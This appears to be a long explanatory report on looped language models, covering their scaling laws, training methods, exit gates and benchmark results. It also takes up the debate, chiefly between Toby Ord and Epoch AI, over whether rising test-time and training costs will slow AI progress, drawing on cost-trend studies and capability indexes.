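*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) counts each run of the block as if it had its own parameters. If N₁ parameters run once and N₂ run r times, generating a token takes 2(N₁ + rN₂) FLOP. Training takes 6(N₁ + rN₂) FLOP per token if the backward pass covers every loop. The table applies these rules to a model with 500 million parameters inside the block and 500 million outside it, trained on 20 billion tokens.

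| Loops in training | Loops covered by the backward pass | Loops in use | Training FLOP | FLOP per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | last 2 | 4 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

Going from one loop to four multiplies both training compute and compute per token by 2.5. Only the last row increases test-time compute without increasing training compute, and that extra compute helps only if the model keeps improving with more loops than it had in training.

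### Training through the loops

The backward pass measures the first loop's effect on the answer by carrying a gradient back through all the later loops, each of which rescales it. Over 16 loops, the gradient shrinks to 0.0015% of its original size if each loop halves it, and becomes about 660 times larger if each loop increases it by half. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) reduces this problem with a gate that initially keeps 88% of the old state in each loop, so about 13% of the gradient gets through 16 loops along the most direct path.

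The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of every loop it covers, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore use truncated backpropagation, which covers only the last few loops. This saves memory and compute, but the gradient is biased because it leaves out how the block's weights affected the earlier loops.

A gradient of the right size can still be uninformative, as with the hidden set of bits. Looping doesn't remove this problem, but every loop uses the same weights, so a model has to learn a repeated step only once and can learn it from short problems.

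Geiping's group trained with a random number of loops, 32 on average, so that the coda would work after any number. The backward pass covered only the last eight loops. Two attempts failed before the main run. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so the model predicted text as well with 1 loop as with 32. Rescaling the state at more points within each layer and lowering the learning rate solved both problems.

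### Learning when to stop

Some tokens are easy to predict and don't need every loop. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models trained with an exit gate that estimates the probability of stopping after each loop. If the gate gives 20% after the first loop and 50% after the second, the chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The model stops once this cumulative probability passes a threshold the user sets.

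During pretraining, the model makes a prediction after every loop, and the loss is the average of the errors, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. The added weight gives those loops more training, which improves them further, until the gate always selects the last loop. Zhu's group prevented this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across loops. They later froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the loss.

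A gate trained to decide when a model stops looping may not generalise to harder problems. Chen trained a model with such a gate to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. The model used about 3 loops for paths of one link but only about 4.5 for paths of 8 to 12 links, where it did no better than guessing. Geiping's model can stop without a trained gate, when another loop barely changes its prediction. This lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56.

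### Two large looped models

Geiping and colleagues trained their 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens. On the GSM8K word problems, with written working, it scored 0% with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the group graded its answers. It roughly matched OLMo-7B, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, on most general benchmarks and did far better on GSM8K.

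Pretraining the looped model took more compute than pretraining OLMo-7B, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP compared with about 1.1 × 10²³. Per token, it used about as much as a 32-billion-parameter transformer would. Geiping's group also trained a version with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens of the same data, the looped model scored 9.0% on GSM8K and the single-pass version scored 1.8%. But the single-pass version had used only about a ninth as much compute, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of looping from the benefit of more computation.

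The Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Zhu's group started with eight loops but reduced them to four after the loss began to spike. The table compares the models with larger Qwen3 models, all before reasoning training.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
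| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| MATH-500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

With four loops, the smaller Ouro model needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, more than the 8 × 10⁹ of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It saves memory for weights, but not arithmetic. By the rules above, its training took less than half as much compute as Qwen's, because Qwen was trained on 36 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that looping was responsible, since the training data differed and Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics.

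In smaller controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but that looping helped models combine facts. This is what one would expect if reusing layers makes multi-hop recall easier.

### Loops compared with parameters

Two studies from 2026 compare looped and ordinary models at equal training compute. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. They made the block shorter as the number of loops rose, so every model ran 20 layers per token. To fit the results, they replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective parameter count:

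N₁ + r^0.46 × N₂

The exponent would be 1 if each loop were as good as a separate copy of the block, and 0 if repeating the block achieved nothing. With an exponent of 0.46, four loops are as good as about 1.9 copies but need the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

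In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) did nearly 600 training runs with up to 16 loops and 919 million parameters. They kept the block the same size, so more loops made the model deeper. Their formula has a ceiling, which they justify partly by noting that a fixed set of weights can hold only limited information.

| Loops, all covered by the backward pass | Value in separate copies of the block, Schwethelm and colleagues | Value in separate copies of the block, Xiong and colleagues |
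|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling in the formula | 3.0 |

The values may differ because the designs differ, but in both studies a loop is worth less than a separate copy of the block that takes the same compute. If the developer can choose any model size, the best choice is not to loop.

At a training budget of 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best ordinary model had 471 million parameters outside its embeddings. A two-loop model with 344 million reached a slightly lower loss but used 8% more training compute. About half its parameters are in the block that runs twice, so it also needs roughly 10% more compute per generated token. Looping therefore makes most sense on phones and other devices with little memory. For a model of fixed size, Xiong and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute should go towards 5.8 times as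 many tokens and only 1.7 times as many loops. *Parcae* (2026) also found that the best numbers of loops and training tokens increase together at a fixed model size.

These studies also clarify when truncating the backward pass is worthwhile. If the model must have eight loops, limiting the backward pass to the last two saves about a third of the training compute at equal loss. But the same compute is enough to train a model with four loops and a full backward pass, which gave a lower loss at all five model sizes tested. Schwethelm and colleagues found that truncation reduced their exponent to 0.38, although the loss improved because the saved compute allowed training on more text. Giving the model two parallel streams to carry information between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, so the value of a loop depends on the model's design.

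Loss may also understate how much loops help with reasoning. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), extra loops had 1.19 times as much effect on simple reasoning tasks as the same extra depth from separate layers. Schwethelm's group found no consistent difference on such tasks or on math problems, but their models were small.

### Supervising every loop

A developer might try to make the gradient more informative by training the model to give the answer after every loop. Chen tested this on the path-finding task, using models with under a million parameters in the loop and training them on paths of up to five links. Half the questions had the answer "yes", and the attention layer let information cross only one link per loop. One loop was therefore too few to determine whether a 12-link path existed, so a method that didn't use a shortcut would be right 50% of the time at that point.

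| Training signal | Accuracy on 12-link paths after one loop | Accuracy on 10-link paths with enough loops |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after the last loop only | 50% | 84% |
| 10% of the weight on the average over all loops | 69% | 50% |
| Equal weight on every loop | 65% | 51% |

Accuracy above 50% after one loop must come from a shortcut, such as guessing from how many links the starting point has. The shortcut reduced the loss in the early loops, but the models that learned it failed on longer paths. These models still had higher average accuracy during training, so a developer looking only at that number would have chosen the wrong method.

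This doesn't contradict the evidence that worked steps help. For this task, the worked step after the first loop would be the set of points reachable within one link, after the second loop the set reachable within two links, and so on. The model can compute each of these sets at that stage. Chen's models instead had to give the final answer before they had the information to work it out. Ouro also makes a prediction after every loop, but many words in ordinary text are predictable early, and its gate can put less weight on predictions made too early.

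### More loops than in training

In Chen's experiments, using more loops than in training helped models solve harder problems only in path-finding. The models had at most eight loops in training, yet a wider version solved 10-link paths, which require at least ten loops. None solved 12-link paths. On nested true-or-false expressions, a model trained on up to eight levels was still over 90% accurate at 14 levels, but it didn't need more loops than in training. On questions about family relationships in shuffled sentences, going beyond the training maximum of 12 loops neither helped nor hurt.

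The gains from adding loops also level off in language models, and *Parcae* found that they follow a predictable curve towards a limit. Geiping's model benefited from more loops when it had more to process. On a set of science questions, its accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no examples, but after about 32 loops when the prompt had 25 to 50 examples.

Geiping's model, with some of its weights averaged over the end of training, reached 47% on GSM8K using 64 loops. That is twice the training average, but the number of loops was sampled at random during training, and about one batch in twenty got more than 64. This isn't extrapolation by Tillman's definition, which ignores only the longest 1% of training compute. Ouro, by contrast, was trained with four loops, and Zhu and colleagues report that its responses to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond that number.

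### Loops and chains of thought

A chain of thought takes up memory because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token to use when processing later ones. In Chen's measurements, the results for 64 written tokens took two to three times as much memory as the entire looped block. That comparison applies to a system that gives one short answer. A looped language model that writes text may have to store results for every loop of every token, unless the loops share storage space. Geiping and colleagues kept only four loops' worth of results per token and saw no drop in performance on the conversation benchmark.

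Loops don't reduce the FLOP needed for serial computation, since running a layer takes the same arithmetic in a loop as it does for a new token. They can be faster because the model doesn't have to finish a full pass and choose a word between steps. But a model that always runs 32 loops does so even for easy words, whereas a model that writes out a result computes it once and can use it for every later token.

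Looped models can learn from ordinary text without worked solutions. However, they need extra compute throughout pretraining, whereas developers can add long chains of thought in a shorter stage afterwards. Zhu's group tried reinforcement learning on Ouro after fine-tuning it on worked solutions, but saw no significant improvement. Standard software for generating attempts quickly is designed for models that use the same layers for every token, which conflicts with early stopping. Training with exactly four loops avoided this conflict but didn't help either, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain.

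People can read a chain of thought, though it may not reflect everything the model computed. A looped model's state between loops is a list of numbers that people can't read directly. Ouro can output a provisional prediction after each loop, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these predictions match its final answers better than written reasoning does. But the predictions show only when the answer changed, not why, so they are less useful than written reasoning for finding a mistake.

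A model can reuse its layers and also write out its reasoning. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro solved 64.7% of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3 8B.

ByteDance's Seed research group took part in the Ouro work, so at least one large AI company has studied looped models trained on trillions of tokens. This doesn't establish that ByteDance uses them in its products. GPT-6 Astra's strong results without written reasoning don't show that it uses loops, because a model's design can't be determined from its test scores.

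## Whether the difficulty of learning slows progress

Written reasoning, loops and teams of agents all make longer computations possible, but a model still has to learn to carry them out. If this learning gets much harder as tasks get longer, AI progress could slow even while compute keeps growing. The argument for a slowdown combines four claims.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Many valuable tasks need deep computations | Conjectured, because nobody has measured the serial depth of ordinary work |
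| Learning these computations from final answers takes far more compute as they get longer | Proved for artificial tasks such as parity, measured in small models, conjectured for natural tasks |
| The ways around this need a verifier, a stronger teacher or long training attempts | Supported by theory and experiments, though models that extrapolate may avoid the long attempts |
| Further gains in ability will therefore cost disproportionately more | Conjectured |

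The last claim doesn't follow from the others alone, because cheaper chips and better training methods could offset the extra compute. It also depends on what counts as disproportionate. A task that takes a person twice as long is usually worth more, so an AI system can spend twice as much on it without becoming less cost-effective. The difficulty of learning slows useful progress only if costs rise faster than the value of the work.

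### Paying for every use

A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for test-time compute on every task. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and does 10 billion tasks. Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task, or 5 cents if people use the model twice as much. If each task also needs $5 of test-time compute, that cost stays the same however much people use the model.

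Ord bases his case for a slowdown on this difference. He thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer chains of thought. Models also improve somewhat when the length of the answer is fixed, but he doesn't think this is enough to drive AI progress. In an essay for Forethought, he adds that if each task takes 100 times the compute, a company's chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. The first system to match a human at some job might also cost more than the human.

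In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expected developers to be able to scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. He thought roughly another tenfold increase was possible beyond that, since GPT-4.5's pretraining had already been that much larger. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as developers' total compute. Ord didn't put a number on the slowdown, but guessed that scaling might matter about half as much as before.

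Ord also warned that reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities that a program can verify and that companies care enough about to train. Benchmarks tend to test the same abilities, so they may overstate progress in others. In a November 2026 test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of benchmark results. This fits Ord's warning, but it is a single test at one organisation and doesn't show whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

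Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world, and because generating one token after another is a poor way to plan. He would rather train systems on video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

One of LeCun's arguments is that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only 0.005% for 10,000. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and still answer correctly, because they can detect a mistake and backtrack. The formula is therefore wrong for mathematics and programming, where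 checking is fairly easy. LeCun's argument about the physical world is harder to assess from these results, since nearly all the tests use text.

### How costs could come down

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Distillation lets smaller models do the same tasks with less compute per token. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software helps too. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass.

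Epoch AI imagines a system that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold each year, the top of its estimated range, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At fivefold, the bottom of the range, it would cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that this decline might slow. Models below some size may be unable to handle long, open-ended tasks however well they are trained, and heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle.

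Ord's Forethought essay itself describes how developers could turn repeated costs into a single training cost. A reasoning model could generate many proofs and programs, and the developer could add the best ones to the next model's training data, which would benefit every later user. Suppose the developer spends $10 million on a million solutions, and the new model can then solve similar problems for $1 each instead of $10. The developer recovers the investment after about 1.1 million problems, ignoring the cost of training on the solutions.

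This works best where a program can check the answers. For essays, Ord suggests editing over several rounds and then selecting for originality, insight and lack of errors. But a model or paid reviewers have to make that selection, and any mistakes become part of the training data. Tasks whose answers are hard to check therefore benefit less from this method, just as they do from reinforcement learning.

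Ord and Epoch AI can both be right about cost because they are describing different customers: costs fall for someone who is happy with existing abilities but rise for someone who always needs the best system. Suppose the newest ability costs $50,000 per task this year, and each year's newest ability costs three times what the previous year's did when it was new. If the cost of every existing ability also falls tenfold a year, then in two years today's newest ability will cost $500 per task, while the newest one at that time will cost $450,000.

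### What studies of cost have found

Most studies measure the cost of existing abilities. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold per year across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so its results support both sides of the question. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a faster fall on two programming benchmarks, equivalent to 64-fold per year.

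*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter from 2023, or 13-fold per year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of two models that score about 75% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 0.04 cents per question about 18 months later.

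The cost decline in Roodman's data also slows. According to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the study in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, costs fell by 66% per quarter at first but by only 32% per quarter after two years. The annual decline thus went from about 75-fold to less than 5-fold. On some tasks, costs stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a method closer to the one governments use to measure inflation. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability, based on 4,605 benchmark scores. He estimated how the price per token changed between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability.

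| Study | What stays fixed | Change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Score on programming benchmarks | Falls about 64-fold |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, using the cheapest method | Falls about 13-fold |
| Louis Zhu, price per token | The model itself | Falls about 7% |
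| Louis Zhu, price per token | Estimated capability | Falls about 40% (95% interval from 10% to 59%) |
| Louis Zhu, price per completed task | Estimated capability | No decline established |

A fall of 40% is less than twofold, so Zhu's estimate is far lower than Roodman's. One reason is that Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Companies rarely cut an existing model's price by much, so prices at equal capability fall mainly when a better model arrives at a similar price. New releases in two months account for half the total decline in Zhu's index, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

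Benchmark scores can also distort these studies' results if models saw the questions in training. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of this barely changed Zhu's ranking of the models, but it considerably reduced the estimated price decline under two of his three statistical methods, because the index depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order.

The cost of completing a task depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. If the price per token falls by 40% and answers get two thirds longer, the cost per task stays the same. Zhu couldn't determine whether this has happened. His token counts came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, which he had to apply to earlier months. He also had counts for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data. His result is therefore too uncertain to contradict Roodman's.

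None of these studies measures the cost of doing the hardest new tasks. Posted prices hint that access to the best systems hasn't become cheaper in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens for o1-pro, more than the $60 it had charged for GPT-3 in 2020.

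### Earlier abilities or new ones

Test-time compute might only give people early access to abilities that larger models would have gained anyway. Ord's Forethought essay gives a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of test-time compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so a hundredfold increase in test-time compute is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute. Pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so developers would have needed two more years to get the same improvement from pretraining.

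On this view, using more compute per answer gives developers two years' progress early, but once they stop increasing that compute, progress returns to the pace set by training.

After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that it could adapt to unfamiliar tasks in a way that earlier language models couldn't. He pointed out that four years of scaling ordinary language models had raised scores on the puzzles only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The two o3 settings scored 76% and 88%. The size of the jump is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on puzzles from the benchmark.

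Later results support parts of both views. GPT-4.5, a very large model without hidden reasoning, scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index in February 2025, about the same as the 136.6 that o1-mini had reached five months earlier. This fits the early-access view. But the full o1 model had already reached 142.7 in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra later solved 92% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles without writing any reasoning, so a single forward pass can now do much of what o3 did with long chains of thought.

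Astra's result doesn't show that larger models would have achieved the same without test-time compute. Its training may have included reinforcement learning on long attempts, or text that reasoning models wrote. Researchers could test this by pretraining a very large model without either of these and giving it the same puzzles. The answer probably also depends on the task. When a calculation has too many dependent steps for one forward pass, writing out the steps gives the model an ability it would otherwise lack. For shorter calculations, doing so may only give models the ability sooner.

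### Steady progress and growing budgets

So far, the main measures of capability show no slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, including some that have been run on only a few models. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

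| Date | Highest-scoring model | Index | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | – |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 13.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 16 |

The increase in the second year could be noise, since o1-mini's 90% interval runs from 133 to 138. Epoch AI describes the trend since September 2024 as a straight line rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The index kept rising quickly for two years, whereas a single boost from reasoning should have produced a jump and then a return to a slower pace. But developers also kept increasing reinforcement learning and compute per answer, so the rise could reflect a series of boosts rather than a lasting change in pace.

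METR, an independent evaluator, measures models' 50% time horizons when they can write out their reasoning. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore no longer use these tasks to tell whether progress on long tasks is slowing.

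Progress can be steady despite rising costs because spending has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Suppose every fourfold increase in spending adds 14 points to the index. A company that quadruples its spending each year then gains 14 points a year, even though each gain costs four times as much as the last. After five years, it would be spending about 1,000 times as much as at the start.

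If the company could then only double its spending each year, it would gain 7 points a year instead of 14. If better methods contributed half of the 14 points and didn't depend on spending, the total would fall only to 10.5. Both cases produce the same trend in the index while spending is still growing quickly, so the trend can't be used to tell them apart.

Revenue has so far helped pay for this growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. In the discussion with Ord, one participant described OpenAI's argument that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. If the value of AI work keeps rising as fast as its cost,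 rising costs needn't slow progress. The supply of chips may still slow it, however. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the largest companies can't increase their share of it indefinitely.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. Globaia summarises an investigation in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It guessed that AI help for researchers explained about 80% of the increase, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Such help could hide the growing difficulty of learning for years, although the finding covers only well-specified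 tasks, which are the easiest to train on.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Redwood Research proposes a useful measure for telling larger tasks apart from heavier use of compute: the cost of AI work as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. Progress can continue if this share stays constant, but if it keeps rising, AI eventually costs more than people. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A commenter suggested checking whether the cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

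AISI's token counts allow a rough version of this test. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an hour-long task that uses a million tokens would cost $10, and a week-long task that uses a billion would cost $10,000. A person paid $100 an hour would cost $100 for the first and $4,000 for the second, so the agent's cost would rise from 10% to 250% of the person's. The true percentages are probably lower, because providers usually charge less for text that agents reread. A proper test would use actual bills, include failed attempts and compare models at the same success rate.

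Evaluators could also give each new model the same amount of money per task as its predecessors. If the newest models did better than their predecessors only with larger budgets, that would support Ord. Continued gains at a fixed budget, particularly on tasks that haven't influenced training, would support Epoch AI. To test the claim about verification, evaluators would have to give several generations of models work like Epoch AI's employee tasks and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

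The years from 2027 will test Ord's forecast, but a slower rise in the index wouldn't by itself confirm his explanation. Companies might slow down because they can't get enough chips, or because they pause training for safety reasons. His explanation would gain support if progress slowed while compute kept growing at its earlier rate, and slowed most on long tasks that are hard to verify. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year after spending growth had fallen sharply, the difficulty of learning long computations would be slowing progress less than he expects.
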